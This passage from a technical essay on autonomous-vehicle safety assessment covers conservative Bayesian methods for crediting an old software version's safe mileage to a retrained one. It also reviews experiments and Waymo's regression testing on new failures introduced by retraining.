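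The worst-case prior gives the rate one of exactly two values, but the assessor doesn't believe this. As Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, that prior is only the most cautious distribution that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. A different question about the same software, such as its chance of surviving the next million miles, has a different worst-case prior.

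### Why the old version's distribution is an optimistic prior for the new one

Littlewood and colleagues studied how likely a new version, B, is to fail after it has passed a number of tests. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old version, A, fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. Before any tests of B, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11, because the two doubts together allow an 11% chance that B fails every time. A thousand failure-free tests lower the figure to 0.00104, since a system that always fails would not have passed them. Ten thousand lower it to 0.001, and further tests cannot reduce it.

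The worst-case figure has a floor because the assessor gave no probability to A being much better than one failure in 1,000, and B need only equal A to satisfy the no-worse claim. If the assessor can also say that A has a 50% chance of never failing, the figure after 10,000 tests drops to 0.000037 and keeps falling. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) builds on the same kind of belief and finds that the old record contributes most while experience with the new system is still limited. It may be defensible to believe that a small program that shuts down a reactor could never fail, but that belief is hard to defend for a neural network that drives in traffic.

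A simpler method is to use the distribution based on everything known about A, including its record, as the prior for B. Littlewood and colleagues prove that this is optimistic when B is certainly no worse than A, although it seems cautious.

For example, suppose A's rate is equally likely to be one event per billion miles or one per million, and B is certainly no worse. An assessor who copies A's distribution gives B the same two possible rates. If B then drives 50 million miles without an event, the higher rate is practically impossible, because it would have produced about 50 events, and B's expected rate becomes one event per billion miles.

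But the no-worse claim also allows B to equal A if A is good and to improve on it a hundredfold if A is bad, causing one event per 100 million miles. Before any driving, this B has a lower expected rate than the copied one. Yet at the mediocre rate, B would still drive 50 million miles without an event about 61% of the time, so an event-free record is only weak evidence against that rate. After such a record, the mediocre rate still has a 39% probability, and B's expected rate is 4.5 events per billion miles, more than four times the figure from the copied prior. A version known to be better can thus deserve less confidence after testing than a copy would, because its failures are rare enough for the tests to miss.

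The gap grows with more testing. In one of the paper's examples, A's failure probability averages about one in 1,000 and B is certainly no worse. After 1,000 failure-free tests, copying A's distribution would give B an expected failure probability of 0.00047, and the worst case is 0.00050. After 100,000 tests, the figures are 0.0000089 and 0.000026, so the worst case is nearly three times as high.

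### How much a little doubt costs

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to a self-driving vehicle update. The required bound is the fatality rate of human drivers, and the goal is a rate a hundred times lower. As in the earlier example from Zhao and colleagues, the assessor is 90% sure that version A meets the goal, and A has driven the 69 million death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in the bound. The assessor has no opinion of version B beyond the claim that it is no worse than A. The paper's formula gives how many death-free miles B needs for the same confidence, with and without A's record.

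| Confidence φ that B is no worse | Miles B needs without A's record | Miles B needs with A's 69 million | New miles that A's record replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 | 69 million |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million | 60 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million | 17 million |

(The paper puts the 177 million at around 170 million, read from a graph.)

When φ is 100%, the two records can be added together as if they came from one version. One per cent of doubt (φ = 99%) reduces the old record's value only slightly, but twenty per cent (φ = 80%) reduces it by three quarters.

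The last row seems paradoxical because B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, although A has a good record and B is probably no worse. The paper considers whether an assessor could instead discard A's record and assess B from scratch. To need only 69 million miles, a fresh assessment would have to start with 90% confidence that B itself meets the goal. The beliefs stated here guarantee only 70%, because the 10% doubt about A and the 20% doubt about the update may add up.

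### When more safe miles on A count against B

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, gave the assessor more inputs, including a separate belief that B meets the goal. Oddly, they still found that, beyond a certain point, additional event-free miles on A reduce confidence in B.

The effect appears in the running example, with a goal of 10⁻⁹ and a required bound of 10⁻⁸. Let the assessor be 90% sure that A meets the goal, 90% sure that B does, and 95% sure that B is no worse than A. The paper's formula then gives these worst-case results:

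| Event-free miles on A | Confidence in B before it drives | Event-free miles B needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 83 million |
| 1 | 89.5% | 89 million |
| 100 million | 91.8% | 58 million |
| 220 million | 92.5% | 48 million |
| 1 billion | 86.2% | 123 million |
| 5 billion | 10.3% | 568 million |

The worst-case prior behind the table has four points:

- With probability 85%, both versions are exactly at the goal.
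- With probability 5%, both are just above the required bound.
- With probability 5%, A fails on every mile and B is at the goal.
- With probability 5%, A is almost perfect and B is just above the bound.

These probabilities satisfy all three of the assessor's beliefs. A's first safe mile rules out the point where A always fails, which slightly lowers confidence in B because B is good at that point. The next 220 million miles mainly reduce the probability that both versions are bad, so confidence in B rises. After that, the record becomes increasingly unlikely for a version that merely meets the goal. At one event per billion miles, A would have had less than a 1% chance of driving five billion miles without an event, so nearly all the probability moves to the point where A is almost perfect and B fails the requirement.

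With Salako and colleagues' goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the turning point comes at 460 million miles instead of 220 million. They also tried a stricter claim, that B has the same chance of being no worse than A within each of a few ranges of A's rate, which helped but did not remove the effect. They found that if the assessor's confidence that B is no worse than A is lower than their confidence that each version meets its goal, the worst-case confidence no longer depends on φ.

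The stated beliefs do not exclude a prior under which a superb A makes an inadequate B likely, although no sensible engineer believes this. Salako and colleagues suggest that the assessor may have overlooked a belief that the evidence supports, or made an error in turning the evidence into mathematics. The strange prior may also be an extreme case of plausible priors, and then the assessor has to accept the unwelcome result.

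### The unconditional-improvement theorem

The missing belief concerns what happens when A is very good. An ordinary no-worse claim is an average over all of A's possible rates. It may be nearly certain for a poor A and false for an excellent one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, replaced it with a claim that holds whatever A's rate is:

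P(X_B ≤ X_A | X_A = x) = φ for every x.

They call this unconditional improvement. In their first example, B is a replacement for A, built separately to the same requirements by a stricter method, and history shows that systems built this way are usually safer. That supports only the claim that B is safer on average, because A may have been an unusually lucky product of the weaker method. In the second, B is A plus an independent safety monitor. B then fails only in situations where A would also have failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher than A's, however good A was. The remaining doubt, 1 − φ, covers the chance that the engineers made a mistake in the design or the analysis.

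Under the unconditional claim, the decline in the table disappears, and a longer record on A never reduces confidence in B. The theorem gives the worst-case confidence in the limit of a very long event-free record on A:

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B].

The reasoning is that as A's safe record grows, probability concentrates on the lowest rates the prior allows for A, which are no higher than ε. With probability φ, B is at least as good as A, so its rate is also at most ε. Otherwise, the worst case is again that B's rate is just above p.

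Setting n_B to zero leaves φ, so if B has driven no miles, confidence that it meets the requirement cannot exceed φ, however long A's record becomes. Even a billion more miles on A would not remove the assessor's doubt about whether the update made things worse.

The expression is also the single-version formula with φ in place of θ. At best, then, a long old record lets the assessor start with confidence φ in B. In the running example with φ = 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so B needs

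ln(19/9) / (9 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 83 million event-free miles.

An assessor with no old record and a prior confidence of 0.5 needs 327 million, so the old record and the no-worse claim together save about 244 million miles. Most of the saving depends on how well the assessor can defend the 0.9:

| φ | Miles on B for 95% confidence | Miles on B for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 327 million | 511 million |
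| 0.8 | 173 million | 357 million |
| 0.9 | 83 million | 266 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 183 million |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, in theory, a regulator's confidence target could be met without any operational testing of B if φ is at least as high as the target. The safety claim would then rest entirely on the old record and the argument that the update did no harm.

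Even 83 million miles is a long way for a version that developers will soon replace. At 4 million miles a week, the hypothetical fleet would need about 21 weeks, but it replaces each version after six. Six weeks of driving would raise confidence from 90% to only 91.8%. To reach 95% in that time, the assessor would have to start at about 93.9%, so driving would contribute roughly one percentage point. (How widely to release the version while those miles accumulate is the subject of the confidence-horizon model for staged rollouts.)

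The theorem assumes that neither version has had an event and that the record on A is very long, which limits how it applies to real fleets. A shorter record gives less confidence. Even when these assumptions don't hold, old mileage alone cannot raise confidence in an undriven version above φ.

### Old scenarios for new ones when the season changes

The most recent extension, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), tries to estimate how many observations from the old context are worth one from the new. Its example is a vehicle that has driven safely in one city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer, with exposure counted in traffic scenarios instead of miles. The required bound is one failure per 1,000 scenarios, and the goal is one per 10,000. The assessor is 80% sure that the vehicle meets the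 goal in each season and 90% sure that it performs no worse in summer than in winter.

They report that with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence rises from 84.4% to about 89.9% as the winter record grows from zero to 1,000 scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or about eight winter scenarios for each summer one. The 2021 formula, applied to the same beliefs, gives a similar ratio of about six to one but lower confidence, rising from 83% to 85%.

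The exchange rate depends on the chosen beliefs and on how much evidence the assessor already has, so it is not a general discount for old evidence. Because the paper uses the ordinary no-worse claim, not the unconditional one, a longer winter record would not keep raising confidence. By the 2021 formula, confidence would start to fall after about 2,200 winter scenarios.

Most importantly for retraining, the software in this example does not change. The change of season measurably affects exposure, and the paper supports its 90% by assuming that adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. Those two percentages do not show why the figure should be 90% instead of 80% or 95%. The paper mentions software updates as a possible change of context but leaves them to future work, and weather statistics cannot indicate whether retraining has made the network more dangerous.

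### Which no-worse claim retraining can justify

Retraining removes some of the old version's failures and may create regressions, situations that the old version handled safely and the new one does not. Let F be the rate of events that retraining removes and N the rate of events that it creates. Then

X_B = X_A − F + N,

and B is no worse exactly when N is at most F. An added safety monitor that can only prevent failures makes N zero by design. Retraining offers no such guarantee. Developers usually know something about F, because they retrain on recorded failures and can check whether the network now handles them. They know much less about N, which may come from situations that nobody thought to test.

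*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers it "likely to be infeasible" to use data from earlier versions of learned software, because the models are not explainable. It also warns against relying on a trend of improvement over past versions, since a general trend does not make every release better, and it calls for some road testing of each version. The warning about trends is sound, but the objection about explainability is less convincing. An assessor doesn't need to explain a network to put a limit on N, but does need evidence about how often the new version fails where the old one did not.

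Evidence that B is no worse than A cannot come mainly from driving. Suppose A has ten fatal events per billion miles and retraining removes half of them. B is then no worse if N, the rate of new kinds of fatal events, is at most five per billion miles. By the zero-event bound, showing this at 95% confidence would take 600 million miles without a new kind of fatal event. Showing directly that B meets the required bound of ten per billion would take 300 million miles without any fatal event, and would not depend on B being no worse than A.

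Retraining poses a further problem for the unconditional claim, because the harm it can do may not shrink as the old version improves. Suppose retraining always removes half of A's events and adds new ones at a rate N, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one event per billion miles. If A has ten events per billion miles, retraining removes five, and the chance that B is no worse is more than 99%. If A has one event per billion miles, the chance is 39%. If A has 0.1, the chance is only 5%, because retraining removes very few events but still adds one per billion miles on average.

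A long safe record is evidence that A is good, and in this example retraining is most likely to make A worse when A is good. A milder version of the strange belief in the 2021 prior is therefore quite reasonable for a retrained network. The theorem requires φ to hold at the lowest rates A could have, where retraining is least likely to satisfy it.

In the same example, however, B would almost certainly meet the requirement. If A has one event per billion miles, retraining would have to create more than 9.5 per billion to push B over the limit of ten, and the chance of that is less than one in 10,000. The trouble is that a no-worse claim counts any increase as a failure, even from one event per ten billion miles to two. An assessor of retrained networks would do better to claim that B adds at most some small rate δ:

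P(X_B ≤ X_A + δ | X_A = x) = φ for every x.

By the same reasoning, the limit formula still applies if ε + δ replaces ε and remains below p. With φ = 0.9 and an allowance of one event per billion miles, B needs 93 million event-free miles instead of 83 million, a small increase in exchange for a claim that can remain true when A is excellent. The result depends almost entirely on what the assessor can show about new failures. With an allowance of four per billion, the exponential distribution would give φ = 0.98, enough to reach 95% confidence without driving B at all. If the mean of N were ten per billion instead of one, φ would be only 0.33.

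How much the assessor can claim depends on the kind of update:

- If developers add an independent monitor and leave the network alone, the unconditional no-worse claim fits well. Crashes caused by false alarms are the main exception.
- If an adapter operates only in heavy fog, N is zero everywhere else, provided that the switch works. Suppose fog accounts for 2% of miles. To limit the events that fog contributes to five per billion miles overall, the fleet would need 12 million event-free miles in fog, instead of 600 million in its usual mix of conditions.
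- If developers fine-tune the whole network on its recorded failures, new failures can occur anywhere. A claim with an allowance δ is possible, but someone has to supply evidence about N.
- If they train a new network from scratch, the old and new versions resemble two separately built products. The history of the training method may support an average no-worse claim, and with it comes the possibility that an exceptionally good A counts against B.

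Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that developers may also change a vehicle to improve its performance, which gives no reason to expect better safety. If an update is meant to give a smoother ride or shorter journeys, F may be close to zero, and even a small N would then make B worse.

Developers could estimate φ from the history of similar updates if they recorded how often those updates made safety worse. Fleet records contain some evidence on this. Where no such history exists, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for bug fixes, reasoning that programmers who try to remove faults succeed more often than not. In the running example, φ = 0.5 means that B needs 327 million event-free miles even with an unlimited record on A. The zero-event bound, which doesn't use the old record, requires only 300 million. The two calculations define confidence differently, but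 an assessor who can defend only 0.5 gains nothing useful from the old miles.

Frequent releases weaken the claim further. All of these theorems compare two situations, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe the problem of many successive changes as still unsolved. Suppose an operator wants to apply the first version's record after eight updates, each with a 90% chance of being no worse than the version before. If the doubts about each update are independent, the chance that none of them made the vehicle worse is 43%. Without independence, it could be as low as 20%. The operator's position may be better than this, because later versions add their own miles and a harmful update may follow one that did more good. But to guarantee 90% across all eight updates without assuming independence, the operator would have to be 98.75% sure of each one.

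## What experiments show when driving networks are retrained

An assessor needs to know how many new failures retraining created before crediting the retrained network with its predecessor's record. Researchers can measure this for frequent failures by running the old and new versions through the same simulated scenarios and comparing the results case by case.

### The same data with a different seed

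The training program usually sets the network's starting weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so retraining with a different seed produces a different network even if the data, design and code stay the same. Any difference in behaviour between the two networks is then due to chance alone.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports an early retraining experiment in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team trained one end-to-end network 12 times to imitate an automated expert. They estimated that the random seed could change the success rate by 23% in an empty town and by up to 42% in dense traffic. Starting from weights already trained to recognize photographs cut the variation to 4% in the empty town, but only to 38% in dense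 traffic. Two of the networks also failed in different ways. One tended to run into the vehicle ahead, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time, so the collision record of one would have described the other poorly.

Average scores on current benchmarks are usually steadier. In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained four systems with three seeds each and tested them on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions. Its standard deviation across seeds was between 0.40 and 1.15 points. That can still obscure a small improvement, and they acknowledge that their method's 0.60-point lead over a control is within seed variation. *CLOVER* (2026) reports scores within 0.02 points of each other across three seeds on NAVSIM, a benchmark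 in which the surrounding traffic does not react to the planned path.

Networks that learn by trial and error can vary much more. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the share of test episodes that ended in catastrophe at the easiest difficulty level ranged from 8% to 50% across networks trained with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Each network drove 50 episodes. With that many episodes, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of at most 7 points, so most of the variation came from training.

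An average can stay the same while individual results change. In *MOVER*, two seeds of one control system each succeeded on 195 of the 220 routes. They may have failed on the same 25 routes or on two entirely different sets of 25, and the totals don't show which.

Individual routes in CARLA are hard to compare because repeated runs of the same route can give different results. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one scenario, all with the same traffic seed, that produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. To count the cases that retraining changed, researchers must therefore first run the old version repeatedly and check how often its results differ.

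In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with repeatable results. When they re-ran 2,048 cases with an unchanged planner, no result changed. They then put a planner through the same series of updates with two different random seeds, and the two versions gave different results in 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios (7% to 23%). Chance in training alone can therefore change the outcome in a substantial share of cases.

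### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate to measure this problem in image classification. A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and the rate is the share of all tested cases that are negative flips. In driving, a negative flip is a regression found in testing.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 scenarios shows how regressions can hide behind a better score:

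| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Old version fails | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The pass rate rises from 90% to 93%, but the new version fails 40 scenarios that the old version handled safely. These make up more than half of its 70 failures. The pass rate also treats all failures as equally serious. If the 70 failures that retraining fixed were hesitant merges and the 40 it introduced were collisions with cyclists, the new version would be more dangerous despite its higher pass rate.

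The totals obey the same equation as the no-worse claim:

new failure rate = old failure rate − positive flip rate + negative flip rate.

The two flip rates correspond to F, the failures that retraining removes, and N, the failures it creates, except that the flip rates count test cases instead of events per mile.

When Yan and colleagues replaced an image classifier with a larger one, the error rate fell from 30.24% to 25.85%, but 4.89% of the test images flipped from right to wrong. This means that 9.28% flipped from wrong to right. When they trained the original network a second time, the error rate was almost unchanged at 30.29%, but 6.44% of the images still flipped from right to wrong.

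If the two networks' mistakes had been independent, however, the rate would have been about 21%. The second network correctly classified 91% of the images that the first got right, but only 21% of those that the first got wrong. A case's old result is therefore good evidence about its new result, even after training from scratch, but far from a guarantee.

### Fine-tuning on new data

When developers fine-tune a network on new examples, the usual training objective doesn't reward keeping old skills, so the network may lose them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *MindDrive* (2025) reports that a driving model improved over two rounds of trial-and-error training in simulation, but further rounds cut its driving score from 78.04 to 73.69 and its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes the decline to overfitting to recent experience.

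*The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models that process both images and text on driving data erodes the general knowledge they acquired earlier. It tests for this using 900,000 questions about unusual road scenes. The benchmark scores only the models' answers, and a model that answers a question about an obstacle badly may still drive past it safely.

The *ContinualDrive* experiment comes closer to a release decision because it compares each updated planner with the one it would replace. Li, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, on seven groups of recorded human driving in sequence. They used four training methods, each with two seeds for one order of the groups and one seed for the reverse order, for a total of 24 runs. They tested the planners in 56 closed-loop simulations, in which the vehicle's actions determine what happens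 next. To pass, a planner had to make reasonable progress for 20 seconds without causing a collision, leaving the drivable area or going the wrong way.

The table gives results for one seed. In three of the four methods, the researchers froze the planner and trained only an adapter. Replay and gradient projection are two ways of protecting old behaviour.

| Training method | PlanTF: passes lost / gained (32 of 56 passed before) | Diffusion Planner: passes lost / gained (48 of 56 passed before) |
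|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 19 / 4 | 14 / 3 |
| Adapter only | 12 / 4 | 28 / 2 |
| Adapter with replay | 9 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Adapter with gradient projection | 9 / 3 | 1 / 3 |

How much of the old result survived depended heavily on the planner and the training method. With replay, Diffusion Planner kept 47 of its 48 passes. Across all 12 PlanTF runs, the updated planners kept only 62% of their original passes, losing 146 and gaining 56 new ones.

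The averages also masked many changes in individual scenarios. A single PlanTF update changed the pass-or-fail result in an average of 26% to 29% of the scenarios outside the group it was training on, while the net pass rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points. In another comparison, the researchers tested PlanTF on each group just after it had trained on that group and again at the end of the series. Over 576 such pairs of tests, it lost 116 passes and gained 117, a net change of one.

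Checking how closely the planned paths matched recorded human driving would not have been enough either. All 12 updated versions of PlanTF had a lower closed-loop score than the original, but 6 of them matched the recorded driving more closely.

In 21 of the 24 runs, the final planner had a lower closed-loop score than the one it would replace. In the other three the score rose, but not by a statistically detectable amount. The runs shared starting planners and test scenarios, so they are not independent trials. Still, an assessor who set φ, their confidence that an update did no harm, at 0.5 would have been too optimistic here.

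A commercial developer may do better, because the researchers retrained the planners on one group at a time and no method kept the original training data. When they trained on all seven groups together, PlanTF's score rose from 0.258 to 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, still below the original planner's 0.528. The original planner, which the researchers had trained themselves, was also fairly weak. Both planners receive lists of objects instead of camera images, so the experiment does not cover perception.

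The test, with 56 scenarios, was also too small to reliably detect changes in the closed-loop score smaller than about 0.14 to 0.17. When the researchers tested the final planners from eight of the runs on 630 scenarios, all eight scored below the originals, including the two that had looked slightly better on the small test.

### New perception with an old driving policy

If developers retrain only the layers that process sensor data, the frozen layers after them receive features they weren't trained on. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this changes the driving.

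In one experiment, researchers replaced a driving system's perception network while keeping its driving policy fixed. The perception network turns camera and lidar data into a compact set of numbers, and the policy had learned by trial and error to act on those numbers. One replacement differed only in its random starting weights. Another used six cameras instead of four, in different positions. A third was trained on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from real roads, although the test took place in the CARLA simulator. In the test, the vehicle had to turn right at a junction without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic.

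The original combination had a driving score of 98.58. The table shows the scores after each replacement, first with no other change and then with three remedies.

| New perception network | No other change | Policy retrained | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random start | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensor layout | 15.31 | 97.56 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
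| Trained on real roads | 34.76 | 35.10 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

The first row is the most striking because the new perception network was about as good as the old one. Each network had its own decoder, which turned its features into an overhead map. On a scale from 0 to 1, the maps' overlap with the true layout was 0.593 for the old network and 0.586 for the new one. With the old decoder applied to the new network's features, the overlap fell to 0.203. The new features contained nearly the same information but encoded it differently.

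A stitcher is a small layer that translates the new features into the old encoding. The linear version multiplies the new features by a matrix A and adds a constant b. To find both, the researchers ran the two perception networks on the same scenes, collected 2,048 pairs of feature vectors, z₁ from the old network and z₂ from the new, and minimized the total squared error:

Σ ‖A z₂ + b − z₁‖².

The convolutional version applies a small learned transformation at every position in a grid of features. The researchers froze the perception network and the old decoder, then trained the transformation so that the decoder would again produce correct maps. For the new sensor layout, this training took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the policy.

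The last row needs some caution. The network trained on real roads perceived CARLA's artificial scenes poorly, which probably explains why retraining the policy did not help. The convolutional stitcher was trained on CARLA data, so it may have improved perception as well as translating the features.

A frozen policy's driving record is therefore no evidence of how it will drive with new perception, unless the features it receives stay compatible. A stitcher can restore that compatibility, but this does not make the old record valid for the new combination. Scores of 98.58 and 98.51 could still come from failures on different routes, and the paper does not compare the routes individually. It also tests only one manoeuvre in closed loop. Stitching may work less well in a jointly trained network, because here both perception networks had learned to produce the same kind of map, so their features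 served the same task.

### Training methods that limit regressions

Developers can also make regressions less likely by changing the training objective. Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old one's output, especially where the old model was right. For each training example, the loss is

ordinary loss + (α + β · r) · ½‖new output − old output‖²,

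where r is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, a departure costs six times as much on an example that the old model got right.

For the larger image classifier, the method had these effects (the positive flip rates follow from the equation above):

| Training of the new classifier | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.85% | 4.89% | 9.28% |
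| Focal distillation | 26.53% | 2.92% | 6.63% |

Focal distillation prevented 40% of the negative flips but lost about 15% of the overall improvement. It also prevented 29% of the positive flips, because a model that stays close to its predecessor keeps some of the predecessor's mistakes. For a no-worse claim, negative flips (N) and positive flips (F) therefore both fall, and the ratio of N to F improved only from 0.53 to 0.44.

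The trade-off can be worse. When the new classifier also had twice as much training data, focal distillation reduced negative flips by about a third but lost about a third of the improvement. A heavier penalty does not always help. In a test with two networks of the same design, raising β to 20 produced more negative flips than ordinary training.

Yan and colleagues still found negative flips after fine-tuning a network from the old weights. Ensembles worked better. When they averaged the outputs of 16 networks in both the old and the new version, negative flips fell to 1.64% with no loss of accuracy. Running such an ensemble in a vehicle would take about 16 times the computing power.

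Later researchers have tried to limit the negative flip rate explicitly. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), one group required the rate to be zero or below a fixed value when a model is updated, then relaxed this requirement into a distillation penalty. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea to cases where the new model still gets the original input right but, unlike the old model, fails after a small, deliberate change to it. The equivalent in driving would be a scenario that the new version still passes, but with less margin.

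Focal distillation is harder to apply to driving than to image classification. An image has one correct label, but several paths through a junction may be safe, and a bad choice may not show until seconds later. Driving researchers have mostly used methods that protect old behaviour more generally.

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. *ContinualDrive* stored 512 examples from each completed group, which added 19% to the number of examples processed in training. Gradient projection instead restricts how the weights change. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and training changes W by ΔW, the output for x stays the same as long as ΔW x = 0. The method finds the main directions in which earlier inputs varied and removes the part of each update that would affect those directions. The protection was only approximate, because the method covered a limited number of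 directions and about 10% of the update leaked through in the one run where leakage was measured.

Both methods prevented Diffusion Planner's worst collapse, which one group of training scenes caused. But they could protect only what the planner had already learned during the series. When the harmful group came first, replay had no stored examples and the planner collapsed anyway.

Diffusion Planner also got worse on a group of high-speed scenes that the researchers never used for the updates. Its average path error there rose from 4.7 metres to 7.9 with replay and 7.2 with projection. More than half of the increase came in the first round, before either method had started, and an unrelated change in how the researchers handled the weights may explain part of it. Even so, low forgetting on the protected groups did not guarantee low forgetting on the unprotected one.

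Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that this reduced forgetting in an end-to-end driver. The paper's own method trains specialists for hard cases and combines them with the general model. The combined system forgot 41% fewer cases than the full planner did after trial-and-error fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned planner rarely collided but drove too cautiously and made less progress.

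### From benchmark scenarios to fatal crashes

All these experiments measure failures that occur in at least a few of every thousand test cases. Mileage evidence is most valuable for much rarer events, and agreement between two versions on a benchmark is only weak evidence that those events happen equally often in both.

If engineers tested the old and new versions on 10,000 randomly chosen miles and found no negative flips, the result would be better than in any of the experiments above. By the zero-event bound, the rate of new failures could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 miles, or 30,000 per 100 million. Few of these failures would be fatal, but if one in 1,000 were, the new version could cause as many as 30 additional deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate of 1.09.

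The engineers would need 3 million miles without a negative flip to limit the added deaths to one per billion miles, the allowance used in the earlier example of a no-worse claim. That may be feasible in simulation, but the figure assumes that one new failure in 1,000 is fatal. If one in ten were fatal, they would need 300 million miles. They cannot determine the right fraction from the old version's crashes, because retraining may create different kinds of failures.

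## What regression tests and replayed logs can carry over

Fleets record every mile they drive. A recording of a cyclist swerving around an open car door remains useful after retraining because it describes the street, whichever network was driving. Developers use such recordings to test each new version before release. This is the cheapest way to look for new failures, which must be limited for a no-worse claim to hold, but the results depend on which scenarios the developers chose and how faithfully they can rerun them.

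### From old miles to test scenarios

Engineers search the logs for crashes, near misses and moments when a test driver took control. They turn each event into a scenario, which fixes the road layout and the movements of other road users, and often add variations, such as a pedestrian who steps out half a second earlier. These scenarios form a regression test suite. Engineers run every new version through it and compare the results with those of the last version.

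When a test driver takes over, the log doesn't show what the software would have done, so the developer has to estimate it. Waymo (2020) described simulating the moments after each takeover as if the software had stayed in control, using models of how other people would have reacted. The company also ran new software on its historical logs. In all, it simulated millions of miles of driverless operation a day.

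A test suite made only from the old version's failures measures F, the failures that retraining removed, but not N, the failures that retraining created. To find the new failures, engineers also have to include situations that the old version passed, both routine driving and near misses.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a working test suite in detail. The suite covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light, and that require urgent braking or swerving.

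The scenarios came from three sources. Engineers listed combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road features, and dropped those that could not produce a conflict. They checked the list against police crash reports, crash investigations and recordings from instrumented cars and dashcams. Waymo's driving supplied more events. For most scenarios, test drivers staged the conflict on a closed track. Engineers then used the sensor data recorded there to test new software in simulation, sometimes changing another vehicle's speed or position to make the conflict more dangerous.

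To pass, a version must do at least as well as NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), Waymo's model of an unimpaired human driver who is watching the road. It must do so in every group of similar scenarios, both on all collisions and on those likely to cause serious injury, so good results with cars cannot compensate for poor results with cyclists. NIEON is a demanding benchmark because the simulation runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it drove the vehicle that had to respond.

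Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo tested its software on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met the test criterion. Waymo had adapted the suite from an earlier one for the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. It dropped scenarios with roundabouts and added others, such as pedestrians breaking out of a crowd and scooter riders veering out of a crosswalk.

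One comparison with the previous release shows how hard a regression can be to interpret. In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, the new release had more simulated collisions. The old release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious, and the release still met the criterion, so it made no further changes. The new behaviour also changed when the NIEON model began evasive action, and compared with the model, the new release had only one extra collision. The benchmark therefore shifts slightly with the version under test, which complicates comparisons between releases.

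Small differences may also be noise. Waymo ran the same software through the suite about ten times, and the collision score for a group usually varied by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios. An average group has about 370 scenarios, so a difference of five or six scenarios could arise with no change in the software.

The choice of test scenarios matters more when a network is retrained than when engineers change known parts of the software. Waymo concentrated on conflicts that separate better drivers from worse ones and added few that the reference driver would easily avoid. Kusano and colleagues reason that more easy scenarios would not affect the comparison, because the software and the reference driver would both avoid the collision. That is plausible when the changes are confined to known parts, but retraining can make a network fail in easy scenarios. The suite also leaves out conflicts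 that Waymo's own vehicle starts, such as by cutting in front of someone. Waymo relies on other methods to cover both omissions, including simulated driving on ordinary logs.

### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

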